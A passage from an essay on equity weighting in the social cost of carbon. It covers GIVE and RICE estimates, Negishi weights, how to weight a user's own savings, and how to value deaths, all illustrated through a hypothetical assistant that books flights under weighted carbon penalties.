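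Americans fall into the second group as soon as their incomes grow. A country with a tenth of American income, growing at 2 percent a year, would take about 116 years to reach today's American level. Until then, a higher η gives its losses more weight.

Suppose some emissions do $100 of damage in the United States and $20 in a country with a tenth of its income, both fifty years from now. Incomes grow by 2 percent a year in both countries, and ρ is zero. The table gives the weighted present value of the damage, rounded to the nearest dollar.

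| | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in the United States | $100 | $61 | $37 | $25 | $14 |
| Damage in the poorer country | $20 | $39 | $74 | $126 | $276 |
| Total | $120 | $100 | $111 | $151 | $290 |

As η rises from 0, the total first falls, because most of the damage is in the country that will be richer than the reference. Then the poorer country's damage dominates and the total rises. The effect of the weights alone grows throughout. At η = 1.4, the total is $151 with weights and $30 with the same discounting but no weights, so the weights multiply it by about 5, even though $151 is only about a quarter more than the $120 at η = 0.

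In GIVE, η also measures aversion to risk, which adds a third influence on the curve. But growth alone can determine whether the rise appears within the range of η that economists usually consider. Anthoff and colleagues tried η values of 0.5, 1 and 1.2 with a ρ of zero. In the default scenario, with moderate growth, the estimates were $356, $299 and $313 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the scenario with the fastest growth, they fell from $202 to $73 and then to $51, presumably because many more of the people harmed will be richer than today's average American.

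So a developer who raises η to protect the poor could end up with a smaller penalty for carbon. To avoid that, the developer would need a separate parameter for discounting, as in models that give each role of η its own value.

### Inequality within countries

GIVE's country weights don't account for inequality within each country. Prest and colleagues, citing Anthoff and Emmerling's *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), say that weighting at a finer level would probably raise their estimates. The direction of the effect depends on who within each country bears the damage.

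Suppose half the people in a country have half the average income and the other half have 1.5 times the average. With η = 1.4, replacing the single national weight with a weight for each group changes the weighted damage as follows.

| How the losses fall within the country | Share borne by the poorer half | Change in weighted damage |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of dollars per person | 50% | +60% |
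| In proportion to income | 25% | +8% |
| In proportion to the square of income | 10% | −23% |

Anthoff and colleagues replaced FUND's regional weights with weights based on national incomes. They assumed that everyone in a region suffers the same loss in dollars, which resembles the assumption in the first row. In the scenario with the fastest growth and a ρ of zero, switching to the national weights raised the estimate by 31 percent if inequality within regions stayed as it was in 2000, by 14 percent if it gradually disappeared by 2300, and by 86 percent if it widened to match the most unequal region. They call these three paths crude, and they still ignored inequality within each country.

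Redistribution within a country can weaken the effect. Suppose the losses in the example fall equally on everyone, but the government compensates people in full and pays for it with a tax proportional to income. The burden then moves from the first row of the table to the second, and the increase shrinks from 60 percent to 8 percent. A more progressive tax could turn it into a decrease. This works only if the compensation reaches the people who were harmed, and it does not narrow the gap between countries, which accounts for all of Prest and colleagues' factor.

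Van der Ploeg and colleagues reach much lower figures because they ask a different question. They replace each year's unequal distribution of consumption with the amount that would produce the same total well-being if everyone received it. Inequality then enters through the discount rate:

r = ρ + ω · (g − η · h)

Here η is aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time, ω (omega) is aversion to inequality over time, and g is growth in average consumption. h is g minus growth in median consumption, so it is positive when inequality is widening.

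If inequality narrows, h is negative and the discount rate rises. With their values of 1 for η and 1.5 for ω, a median that grows 0.1 percentage points faster than the average adds 0.15 points to the rate. People in the future are then better off than average growth alone would suggest, so preventing damage to them is worth less today.

Their estimate for 2020 is $125 a tonne if they leave out inequality between people alive at the same time. It drops to $81 if that inequality keeps falling, as past trends suggest, and rises to $213 if it grows. The gap between rich and poor affects the rate only when it changes, so a constant gap would leave the estimate at $125. Their main method also gives a loss no extra weight when a poor country or household suffers it. The $81 estimate is therefore compatible with the factor of 8, which measures the effect of that extra weight.

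### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most recent weighted figures come from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Its table of recommended values, *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (July 2026), puts the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €345 with a ρ of 1 percent and €990 with a ρ of zero. For emissions in 2050, the values rise to €485 and €1,240. The agency states on its web page *Greenhouse gas emissions* that its values include equity weights for different world regions, and it cites Prest and colleagues for the method.

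The values have risen since Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2024), which gave €300 and €880 for a tonne emitted in 2024. Some of the increase comes from stating the new values in 2025 prices, and some from the later year of emission, since the lower value already rose by about €6 a year in the older table.

These figures are of the same order as Prest and colleagues' range of $400 to more than $1,300, but somewhat lower. This is expected because Germany uses German income as its reference, and a lower reference income gives everyone a smaller weight. The currencies, price years and values of ρ also differ, and the table has no unweighted values, so it cannot confirm the factor of 8. Even if it did, it would not be fully independent evidence, because the agency's *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2026) has a section on the GIVE model, which Prest and colleagues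 used.

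## Is it neutral to leave the weights out?

Adding up dollars without equity weights treats a dollar lost by a poor person as fully offset by a dollar gained by a rich one. Anyone who does this while believing that a dollar does more for the poorer person is giving the richer person's well-being more weight. This counts against the argument, often made by people who distrust equity weights, that leaving them out takes no side between rich and poor.

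### Two people and one sum

Suppose an option brings $100 to someone with an income of $200,000 and costs $60 to someone with an income of $20,000. The net gain is $40. At η = 1, a small change in well-being equals the change in dollars divided by income, so the richer person gains 0.0005, the poorer person loses 0.003, and total well-being falls by 0.0025.

To turn that loss back into a gain of $40, an analyst would have to multiply the richer person's change in well-being by 200,000 and the poorer person's by 20,000 before adding them. So the plain sum gives a unit of the richer person's well-being ten times the weight of a unit of the poorer person's. The ratio rises to 25 at η = 1.4 and to 100 at η = 2, so the more strongly someone believes that money matters more to the poor, the more a plain sum favours the rich by their own standard.

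The same holds for any small change in income Δyᵢ, because

Δyᵢ = [1 / u′(yᵢ)] · [u′(yᵢ) · Δyᵢ]

The second bracket is the change in well-being, and the first is the weight on it. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) shows that this equivalence holds for benefit-cost analysis in general and describes ordinary dollars as "implicitly Negishi-weighted". On the residential street, where the residents have half the reference income, an assistant that sets every weight to one counts the driver's well-being about 2.6 times as much as a resident's at η = 1.4.

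Doubts about comparing well-being between people don't make the plain sum neutral either. An economist who refused to make any such comparisons could approve a change only if nobody lost by it, and so would have no opinion on the short cut. The short cut passes the Kaldor-Hicks test whether the residents are rich or poor, because the test treats who loses as irrelevant, and that is a view about distribution.

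### Negishi weights

The weight in the first bracket is named after the economist Takashi Negishi. In 1960 he proved that, under standard assumptions, competitive markets reach the same outcome as someone who maximises a weighted sum of utilities, if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income at that outcome. At η = 1 the weight is proportional to income, so Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post on the subject, describes the method as multiplying each effect on a person's utility by that person's wealth.

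Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that the analyst guesses the weights, compares each person's spending with their budget, and keeps adjusting the weights until the two match for everyone. The weights therefore depend on who owned what at the start. By the theorem, the market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But many other outcomes are also efficient, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer this one.

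*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2026) gives two practical reasons why climate modellers adopted the weights. They wanted to rule out transfers between regions and to obtain one carbon price for the whole world. In a model that adds up regional utilities without the weights, moving money from rich regions to poor ones can raise the total until incomes are equal. Modellers considered transfers on that scale politically unrealistic. One team that Stanton quotes feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

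Negishi's own method gives each region one weight for all time, which still allowed large transfers between regions in some periods. According to *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024), Nordhaus and his co-author Yang first limited international borrowing in RICE, the regional version of the DICE model. This stopped the transfers but left regions with different carbon prices. They then recalculated the weights for each period so that an extra dollar added the same amount to the weighted total in every region. Moving a dollar between regions no longer raised that total, and every region had the same carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

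Stanton objects on ethical grounds that these models make human welfare count for more in richer places. In Lang's runs of RICE for 2025, the weight on an American's utility is roughly 70 times the weight on an African's. Stanton also finds the models inconsistent, because they apply diminishing marginal utility across time but suppress it between regions. At η = 1, a dollar of damage counts half as much if it falls on a future person with twice today's income, but it counts no more than usual if it falls on someone today with half the average income.

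The theoretical objection is to recalculating the weights each period. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1.5, a region growing at 4 percent a year should add 6 percentage points to its discount rate, and one growing at 1 percent should add 1.5. The recalculated weights impose one average rate on both. Lang cites work by Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling showing that this distorts how much regions save and that the result isn't Pareto efficient. Negishi's theorem therefore doesn't support the version RICE uses. Dennig and Emmerling would drop these weights and accept different carbon prices wherever money cannot move freely between countries.

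Modellers can reply that they are simulating markets and not making recommendations. Lang quotes Nordhaus as writing that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximization "is purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This defence is reasonable for a simulation, but a developer cannot use it for a penalty, because the assistant acts on whichever option scores highest.

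### How much the choice changes a carbon price

Lang ran a twelve-region version of RICE with Negishi weights and then with equal weights on everyone's utility, allowing no transfers between regions in either run. The results below use η = 1.5 and ρ = 1.5 percent, with prices in 2022 dollars.

| | Carbon price in 2025, per tonne | Cumulative emissions compared with Negishi | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
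| Negishi weights | $25 | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one global price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

Equal weights raise the single price by about 15 percent, or by 21 percent with a ρ of 0.1 percent. Either increase looks tiny beside the factor of nearly 8 by which equity weights raise the social cost of carbon. The main reason is that Lang weights the cost of cutting emissions as well as the damage. A global carbon price makes poor regions pay for cuts too, and the dollars they pay also get a high weight. Lang's formula for two regions can be rearranged as

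price = unweighted damage per tonne × (average weight on damage / average weight on cost)

Lang illustrates the formula with a poor South that has 3.7 times the population of a rich North, where incomes are 3.2 times as high. In the next table, η = 1, the North's weight is one, and cutting emissions is assumed to be equally hard in both regions relative to the size of their economies.

| Damage in the South, relative to its economy | Average weight on damage | Average weight on cost | Change in the single price |
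|---|---|---|---|
| Half the North's | 1.81 | 2.18 | −17% |
| Same as the North's | 2.18 | 2.18 | none |
| Twice the North's | 2.54 | 2.18 | +16% |

In the last row, weighting multiplies the damage by about 2.5 but also more than doubles the cost, so the price rises by only 16 percent. The two kinds of estimate also differ because economists usually calculate an equity-weighted social cost of carbon for the emissions they expect, while Lang looks for the best emissions path.

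The multiplier is large again when prices can differ between regions. Each region's price is then the weighted damage to the whole world, with that region's own income as the reference. The American price is more than 13 times the Negishi price, and the African price is a fifth of it. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions but fall by more elsewhere. So the 15 percent applies to a charge that everyone pays, while the factor of nearly 8 applies when someone at the American reference income pays to avoid a tonne.

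The first row of the table shows the effect reversing. Lang proves that equal weights lower the single price if the poor region's share of the damage is smaller than its share of the cost of further cuts. In that case, the poor region would prefer a lower global price than the rich one would. Slower population growth in poor regions makes this reversal more likely, as does faster growth in their incomes in most realistic cases. With regional prices, total emissions could also rise if the poor regions' smaller cuts outweighed the rich regions' larger ones, though a wide income gap makes that less likely.

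In RICE, the direction of the effect on the single price depends on Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang removed Africa from the utilitarian sum, the carbon price stayed close to the Negishi price and peak warming returned to 3.00°C. Peak warming also returned to that level when Lang gave Africa the United States' damage function. The 15 percent figure therefore depends on damage estimates for one region in one model.

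The finding for regional prices has wider support. In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) found that regional prices led to a lower peak temperature than a single price in both RICE and FUND. But the single price they used also maximised total utility, so their study doesn't test Negishi weights directly.

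### Who holds the right to pollute?

Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) argue in *Coase Meets Negishi* that treating climate change and global inequality as separate problems still leaves a distributional choice open. Climate change and climate policy create their own gains and losses, and many efficient outcomes divide those losses differently. This argument applies to a defender of plain sums who might accept all the points above but still want to keep the two problems separate.

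Lang and colleagues derive a set of welfare weights from each of several rules about property. If emitters have a right to pollute, the people who benefit from emission cuts must pay for them. If everyone has a right to be free of pollution, the polluters must pay. Each rule leads to its own efficient outcome, and the outcomes differ only in who bears the cost of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Both rules require payments between countries, which Lang and colleagues use to define finance for emission cuts and compensation for "Loss and Damage", both of which governments already negotiate over.

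Negishi weights implicitly reflect a mixture of the two rights. No money changes hands under them, so emitters pay for their own cuts but owe nothing for the damage that remains.

An assistant with every weight set to one reproduces that mixture on a small scale. The driver takes the short cut and pays the residents nothing for their $10 of harm, whereas under a right to quiet the driver would owe them $10. If the harm were $13, the driver would stay on the main road and lose $12 without compensation, whereas under a right to drive the residents would have to pay the driver at least $12. A developer who sets the weights to one has chosen between these arrangements, perhaps without noticing.

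This means a developer cannot avoid distributional choices by ignoring income. It doesn't justify equity weights, though, because the property-rights weights depend on who holds the right, not on whether that person is poor. If polluters must pay, they owe compensation to rich and poor victims alike.

### What the plain sum is good for

The plain sum is still useful, even to someone who cares most about the poor, because it shows whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. When equity weights lead the assistant to reject the short cut, the unweighted figures show that taking it would leave both sides better off if the driver paid the residents $11. The weighted total does not show this. If there were a cheap way to make the payment, rejecting the short cut would waste $2.

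A dollar measure is also easier to check. A user can compare $60 of extra fare with $37 of carbon damage without having heard of η or a reference income. If a developer publishes the unweighted harm for each income group, critics can apply their own weights, which they can't do with a single weighted total.

However, a dollar figure may already include an adjustment. Bressler and Heal point out that estimates of the social cost of carbon typically use purchasing-power dollars, which account for lower prices in poorer countries. Suppose a household loses $100 at market exchange rates in a country where prices are a third of the American level, so the analyst records a loss of $300. A policy that causes this loss and brings an American $200 fails the plain sum, even though the American could fully compensate the household and keep $100. So the usual unweighted figure doesn't strictly follow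 the Kaldor-Hicks test either.

Bressler and Heal, who write mainly about how to value deaths, accept the case for unadjusted willingness to pay when the same people bear the costs and receive the benefits, or when something else compensates the losers. The first situation might apply to the residential street. If most residents drive and use the same assistant, each loses some quiet at home and gains shortcuts elsewhere, but a household without a car only loses. Neither situation applies to the flight. The passengers get the trip while most of the damage falls on other people, and no world tax authority compensates people in Niger for American emissions. A developer who sets every weight to one for carbon therefore has to justify that choice, just as they would have to justify any other weight.

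## Must the user's own costs be weighted too?

An assistant that weights third parties' losses by their income must also weight the user's savings by the user's income. Otherwise its decisions depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of reference income, and it asks too much of poor users and too little of rich ones.

Suppose a user can choose between two flights to the same city. One is $150 cheaper but emits 0.3 tonnes more carbon dioxide. At the unweighted $190 a tonne, the extra emissions count as $57 of harm, so the assistant books the cheaper flight. At $1,300 a tonne, roughly what Prest and colleagues calculate with equity weights, they count as $390, so it books the cleaner one. The $1,300 depends on contested choices about η and discounting. The examples below keep η at 1.4, the value used for the $1,300 estimate, unless stated otherwise.

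### The reference income as a unit

The $1,300 is an amount of money to someone with the median American income, because that is the reference. If the developer switches from y_ref to some other reference income, y_new, each person's weight becomes

(yᵢ / y_new)^(−η) = (y_new / y_ref)^η · (yᵢ / y_ref)^(−η)

The first factor on the right is the same for everyone, so switching the reference multiplies every weighted cost and benefit by the same positive number. As Anthoff and colleagues point out, this doesn't change which policies pass a benefit-cost test. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing a unit.

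*Equity is more important for the social cost of methane than climate uncertainty* (Errickson, Keller and colleagues, 2021) puts the damage from a tonne of methane, with η = 1, at $8,290 if the reference is average consumption in the United States and at $134 if it is average consumption in sub-Saharan Africa. The two figures express the same damage in different units, because an average American who lost $8,290 would lose as much well-being as an average person in sub-Saharan Africa who lost $134.

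Errickson and colleagues' other results confirm that only the unit differs. The ratio of the two figures is about 62, which at η = 1 is also the ratio of the two regions' consumption. At η = 1.5, the ratio of the estimates should therefore be 62 to the power of 1.5, or about 487. Their estimates at that value are $34,100 and $70, a ratio of 487.

The result holds only if the analyst weights every cost and every benefit against the same reference. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023, since withdrawn) required this of agencies that chose to use income weights. It also warned that the incomes of those who pay for a regulation, not only of those who benefit, can greatly change the result.

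### Weighted harms and unweighted savings

An assistant that compares a weighted harm of $390 with an unweighted saving of $150 meets that condition only if the user has the reference income. For any other user, the two amounts are in different units.

Suppose the developer lowers the reference income from the American median to a quarter of that. The weighted harm falls from $390 to about $56 while the saving stays at $150, so the assistant now books the cheaper flight, even though nothing about the flight, the user or the people harmed has changed. A developer who wanted to please customers could get the cheaper flight booked for all of them by setting the reference at half the American median, and could describe this as a technical adjustment.

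Weighting third parties' dollars but not the user's also gives users' well-being strange weights, because unweighted dollars favour the rich. The assistant would count the well-being of a user with four times the reference income about seven times as much as a third party's, and that of a user with a quarter of the reference income about one seventh as much. It is hard to think of a moral view that would support this. A utilitarian would count everyone's well-being equally, and a prioritarian would favour the poorer user. Someone who thinks an assistant owes its user special loyalty would presumably want that loyalty for every user, whatever they earn.

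Anthoff and Tol (2007) argue in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* that governments have made a similar mistake. At the time, the British government and the European Commission used equity-weighted estimates of climate damage to judge domestic policies, but did not use equity weights in other policy areas. As a result, an illness in Europe counted for less if climate change caused it than if air pollution did. Anthoff and Tol call equity weights "an all-or-nothing thing". By the same reasoning, a developer who weights carbon emissions but not traffic noise would give the same poor household a high weight for harm from emissions and a weight of one for harm from noise.

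### A rule that weights both sides

A utilitarian would book the cheaper flight if it adds more to the user's well-being than it takes from everyone else's. Let B be the saving in the user's own dollars and y_u the user's income. For small amounts, the condition is

y_u^(−η) · B > Σᵢ yᵢ^(−η) · hᵢ

Dividing both sides by marginal utility at the reference income, y_ref^(−η), gives

(y_u / y_ref)^(−η) · B > H

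where H is the total harm at the reference income's weights, or $390 for this flight. Moving the user's weight to the other side gives the consistent rule:

B > H · (y_u / y_ref)^η

The right-hand side is the penalty in the user's own dollars. The reference income doesn't affect it, because a higher y_ref raises H and lowers the second factor by the same proportion. Applying the rule is the same as using the user's income as the reference. Anthoff and colleagues recommend this for anyone who must compare climate damage with their own costs. They call this perspective Kantian because it values other people's losses as if they fell on the person deciding.

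For a user with a quarter of the median American income, the second factor is (1/4)^1.4, or 0.144. The penalty is about $56, which is less than the $150 saving, so the assistant books the cheaper flight. The table applies the rule to other users.

| User's income, relative to the US median | Price per tonne | Penalty for 0.3 tonnes | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $52 | $16 | Cheaper |
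| One quarter | $187 | $56 | Cheaper |
| One half | $493 | $148 | Cheaper |
| Equal | $1,300 | $390 | Cleaner |
| Twice | $3,431 | $1,029 | Cleaner |
| Four times | $9,054 | $2,716 | Cleaner |

The decision changes at about 51 percent of the median American income.

If the assistant charged the user at a quarter of the median the full $390, it would reduce total well-being. That user's dollars have a weight of about 7, so giving up $150 hurts them as much as losing $1,045 would hurt someone at the median. The cleaner flight would prevent only $390 of harm on the same scale. This would defeat the developer's purpose in adopting equity weights, which was to help poor people, because a poor user would lose more than others gained.

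For a user at a quarter of the median, the consistent price is $187 a tonne, almost the same as the unweighted $190, so the assistant behaves much as it would without equity weights. For still poorer users, the consistent price is lower than the unweighted one. Errickson and colleagues' estimates, like Lang's regional carbon prices, show the same pattern across countries. Without weights for income differences between regions, every region should compare the cost of cutting a tonne of methane with $658 of damage. With those weights, the United States should use $8,290 and sub-Saharan Africa $134.

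When different people face different prices for emissions, some worthwhile cuts aren't made, and Errickson and colleagues suggest that trade in emission permits could recover part of the gain. In the flight example, the rule would have a user at the median spend up to $390 to avoid 0.3 tonnes, while the poorer user's assistant refuses to spend an extra $150 on the cleaner flight. If the median user paid the poorer user $200 to take that flight, the poorer user would be $50 better off, and the median user would have bought a reduction worth $390 under the rule. An assistant serving one user at a time has no obvious way to arrange this.

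The rule needs no weights if the user compensates everyone harmed. Anthoff and Tol find that equity weights disappear from the calculation when a government pays such compensation, because the payer then bears the whole loss. A user who booked the cheaper flight and paid the victims $57 would keep $93, and nobody else would lose. But such payments are as impractical here as on the residential street.

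A developer might also deny that an assistant should care about strangers as much as about its user. One of Anthoff and Tol's formulas represents partial concern for people abroad by multiplying their well-being by a factor φ (phi) between 0 and 1. An assistant could multiply its whole penalty by such a factor, and would then book the cheaper flight for the user at the median if φ were below about 0.38. Because the factor is the same for every user, it favours users over third parties without favouring rich users over poor ones.

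Finally, the weights are accurate only for small amounts, and the user's own cost may be large. Suppose the cleaner option costs $3,000 more and the user's income is $10,000. At η = 1.4, losing that much hurts about 28 percent more than the formula implies, so an assistant following the rule would sometimes choose the cleaner option when it shouldn't.

### What the assistant has to know about the user

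The consistent penalty depends on the user's income, so the assistant has to know that income or guess it. Both raise problems of privacy and of treating users differently, which are matters for product design. If the assistant guesses twice the true income, the penalty will be 2.6 times as large as it should be. But a rough guess is enough for many decisions. For these two flights, the assistant only needs to know whether the user earns more or less than about half the American median.

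The user may not be the one who keeps the saving. If an employer pays for the flight, the company saves the $150. OMB told agencies to ask who ultimately bears a cost, since a manufacturer may pass part of it on to customers and divide the rest between its owners and workers. A company's savings can spread in the same way, so the traveller's salary would be the wrong income to use when weighting them.

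The developer also has to measure the user's income the same way as the reference income. OMB recommended counting income after taxes and government benefits, and told agencies to consider how to adjust for household size. Exchange rates can cause a larger error. Suppose the reference income is $40,000 and a user earns $10,000 at market rates in a country where prices are a third of the American level. In purchasing-power dollars, the user's income becomes $30,000 and the penalty about $261. But the $150 saving has to be converted too, to $450, so the assistant should still book the cheaper flight. If the developer converted only the income, the assistant would compare $150 with $261 and book the cleaner flight.

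Benefits other than money need similar care. Suppose the cheaper flight is also an hour shorter, and the developer values everyone's time at $30 an hour. OMB pointed out that averages like this often include an income weight already. If the $30 is in dollars at the reference income, it equals about $4 of the poorer user's own money, so the assistant should add $4 to the $150.

If the assistant can't tell what the user earns, it should average the possible weights rather than the possible incomes. Suppose the user is equally likely to have the median American income or a quarter of it. The average income is 62.5 percent of the median. At that income the penalty on the cheaper flight is $202, which is more than the $150 it saves, so the assistant would book the cleaner flight. But the weight on the user's dollars is either 1 or about 7, which averages to about 4. The $150 saving therefore has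 an expected value of $597 at the reference income, more than the $390 of harm, so the assistant should book the cheaper flight. Averaging the incomes gives the wrong answer because it understates how much the money would matter to the poorer user.

A developer who wants one price for all users can apply the same arithmetic. A price of $1,300 a tonne would be right only if every user had the median American income. If half of them have a quarter of that income, and both groups would avoid the same amount of carbon at any given price, the best single price is $1,300 divided by the average weight of about 4, or $326 a tonne. Lang's formula for a single global carbon price includes the same correction. The penalty for 0.3 tonnes is then $98, so the assistant books the cheaper flight for everyone. This price is too low for users at the median, who should take the cleaner flight. But a single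 price high enough to change that would also make the poorer users pay $150 for a reduction worth only $56 in their own dollars.

### Poorer people who gain from the purchase

So far the penalty has included only losses. A user's spending also provides income for third parties, some of whom are as poor as the people whom climate change harms. If G is the total of these gains at the reference income's weights, the rule becomes

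B > (H − G) · (y_u / y_ref)^η

Conventional analysis often leaves out such gains because someone else's loss cancels them. OMB called these offsetting gains and losses transfers. It let agencies ignore transfers when they added up unweighted dollars, but required them to include both sides if they used income weights.

This can change the decision in the flight example. Suppose the user earns the median American income and would spend the $150 saving at the destination, where hotel and restaurant workers earn a tenth as much, so an extra dollar for them has a weight of about 25. If just $10 ends up as extra income for these workers, their weighted gain is $251. The net penalty falls from $390 to $139, which is less than the $150 saving, so the assistant books the cheaper flight.

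That calculation assumes that the extra fare for the cleaner flight only covers its higher costs. If some of the extra fare is profit, the airline's owners gain, and the assistant should weight their gain according to their incomes. The calculation also assumes that the user would not have spent the money on equally poor workers elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies when an assistant advises against a purchase altogether. Cancelling a holiday that emits one tonne of carbon dioxide prevents $1,300 of weighted harm, but it does just as much if workers at a tenth of the reference income lose a total of $52. An assistant might also choose local vegetables over air-freighted ones to avoid 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide. This prevents $13 of weighted harm, which a loss of 52 cents to equally poor growers would cancel.

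These amounts are illustrative, not taken from a study of tourism or farming. The real gains to workers could be much smaller than what the user spends. A hotel worker who earns $40 for a day's work, but could have earned $30 elsewhere, gains only $10. A foreign owner may keep most of the hotel bill, or landlords may raise rents when wages go up. OMB warned that the people who first receive a transfer are not always the ones who end up better off. Taxes also reduce the gain. In OMB's example, a group whose wages rise by $100 and who pay 20 percent in tax gains $80, and the other $20 goes to the government. The right weight for that $20 depends on what the government does with it, which analysts often do not know.

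OMB advised agencies not to rely mainly on weighted results when they could not adequately identify who gains and who loses. An assistant will rarely know who picked the beans or cleaned the room, so this advice counts against using weights for many purchases. But a developer who applies weights to carbon anyway should not leave out the gains to workers and farmers because they are harder to measure. Otherwise, a dollar that a poor farmer loses to drought would have a weight of 25, while a dollar he loses to a missed export order would have a weight of zero, which would bias the assistant against buying from poor countries. A rough estimate for each country and type of purchase would probably be more accurate than zero.

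## How should deaths, vulnerability and distance be counted?

Deaths may account for as much as three quarters of the estimated cost of climate change, according to Viscusi, so the social cost of carbon depends heavily on how analysts price them. Income can affect that price twice, because poorer people pay less to reduce a risk to their lives, which lowers the price, and an equity weight then raises it. The two effects cancel only under certain conditions.

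### Three ways to price a death

The value of a statistical life is the money value economists place on preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. In Viscusi's example, workers earn an extra $1,200 a year for facing a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand such workers together earn an extra $12 million a year and can expect one death among them, so the value is $12 million, close to what some US agencies use. This figure reflects how people trade money against small risks and is not the price of any particular person's life.

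People with more money pay more for safety. If vᵢ is the value for person *i* and v_ref is the value at the reference income, the usual formula is

vᵢ = v_ref · (yᵢ / y_ref)^ε

where the Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. At ε = 1, someone with a tenth of the reference income has a tenth of the value. Multiplying by the equity weight gives

v_ref · (yᵢ / y_ref)^(ε − η)

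If ε equals η, the exponent is zero and every death counts as v_ref. *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Shimberg 2023), an undergraduate essay at Yale, proves this for the deaths in the social cost of carbon, following Bressler and Heal.

Suppose one of an assistant's options adds 0.00001 expected deaths, spread over a million people. At $12 million per death, that is $120 of harm. The table shows how this amount changes if those people have a tenth of the reference income and ε is 1.

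| Treatment | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value that rises with income | $12 | $12 |
| One equal value | $120 | $120 |
| Income-based value times equity weight | $120 | $301 |
| Equal value times equity weight | $1,200 | $3,014 |

The last row counts poverty twice, the same mistake as weighting an average price for lost sleep. It makes a poor person's death count ten or 25 times as much as the death of someone with the reference income. Using US incomes, Viscusi shows that if agencies applied η = 1.4 to an equal value of $12 million per death prevented, they could justify spending $50 million to prevent one death among people with incomes of $25,000. To justify the same spending for people with incomes of $1 million, they would need to prevent 156 deaths.

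Using an equal value for deaths while leaving other harms unweighted causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant could avoid the $120 risk by choosing an option that costs the same poor community $50 in lost crops. With an equal value and no weights, it chooses the crop loss. But the community would pay only $12 to avoid the risk, so its members would rather keep the crops. Weighting both harms at η = 1 values the risk at $120 and the crops at $500, so the assistant would accept the risk, as the community prefers. Bressler and Heal prefer full weighting for this reason, though they rank an equal value for deaths above values that rise with income.

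A developer who values all deaths equally must also decide what that value should be. Shimberg's results imply that average American income is about 3.6 times the world average, so at ε = 1 an American value of $12 million per death corresponds to a world value of about $3.3 million. Either could be right, because each is measured relative to a different reference person's income. But it would be a mistake to price deaths at $3.3 million while weighting crop losses against American income.

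If the assistant also weights the user's own costs, and ε equals η, the penalty for any third party's death, in the user's money, is the user's value of a statistical life. The assistant then treats a small risk to a stranger as the user would treat the same risk to themselves. For a user with a quarter of the reference income and η = 1, the $120 becomes $30, whether the people at risk are rich or poor.

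### The 1995 dispute

Governments argued over these values in 1995. A draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one. India's environment minister called the procedure "absurd and discriminatory". According to Shimberg, delegates from China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru joined India in asking for one value for everyone, set at the highest estimate.

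David Pearce, the economist who led the chapter, refused to change it. He argued that it had passed two peer reviews and that political delegates could not make its authors revise it. The negotiated summary for policymakers implicitly rejected the chapter's approach. Michael Grubb, another lead author, later wrote that the confrontation "came closer than anything else to wrecking the IPCC".

Grubb thought the objecting governments were basically right. In his view, values based on willingness to pay make sense when a government chooses between its own projects, but not when some countries inflict the damage on others. Kaufman (2022), in *How the Unequal Effects of Climate Change Broke Economists’ Favorite Tool*, reports a similar distinction from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein points out that the US government does not make poor people buy expensive cars with high safety ratings,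 though a high enough value on their lives could justify it. They would have to pay for safety they don't think is worth the price. People put at risk by emissions are not paying for the cuts, so this argument does not justify placing a lower value on their lives.

The same distinction applies to an assistant. When it chooses between a cheap rental car and a safer one, the user's willingness to pay is the right guide to how much the user's safety should count, but a poor guide to how much a stranger's should.

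The delegates' demand for the highest value also makes sense if rich countries pay for the cuts, since equity weights give that same value when the reference income is a rich country's and ε equals η. The highest value would be a bad rule for a poor country spending its own money. Sunstein, whom Shimberg quotes, thinks it would be "disastrous" for China or India to adopt the American value. The IPCC's 2001 report settled on an average value for all countries and described it as adjusted for equity.

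The disputed method is still in use in the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of $190 a tonne, which assigns higher values to deaths in richer countries. Shimberg quotes a radio report that the estimate counts one American death about as much as nine deaths in India or 55 in Somalia. An assistant that adopted the $190 figure would adopt those ratios too. With ε = 1 and η = 1.4, equity weighting would make a death in India count about 2.4 times as much as an American one, and a death in Somalia about five times as much, rather than making them equal.

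### Should deaths be exempt from the weights?

In its final 2023 guidelines, OMB told US agencies not to apply income weights to deaths. Agencies already used one value of a statistical life for all Americans, and OMB reasoned that this amounted to weighting because that value rises with income at the same rate as marginal utility falls. This assumes that ε is also 1.4. Viscusi, a peer reviewer of the draft, had criticised it for lacking this exemption.

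Viscusi nevertheless rejects the reason OMB gave. Most of the labour-market evidence he reviews, some of it his own, puts ε well below 1.4:

- Two sets of models in a 2003 meta-analysis that he co-wrote gave 0.46 to 0.61.
- A 2014 review of earlier meta-analyses gave 0.61 to 0.62.
- A 2017 study that he also co-wrote gave 0.53 for the United States after correcting for selective publication, and 0.72 without the correction.

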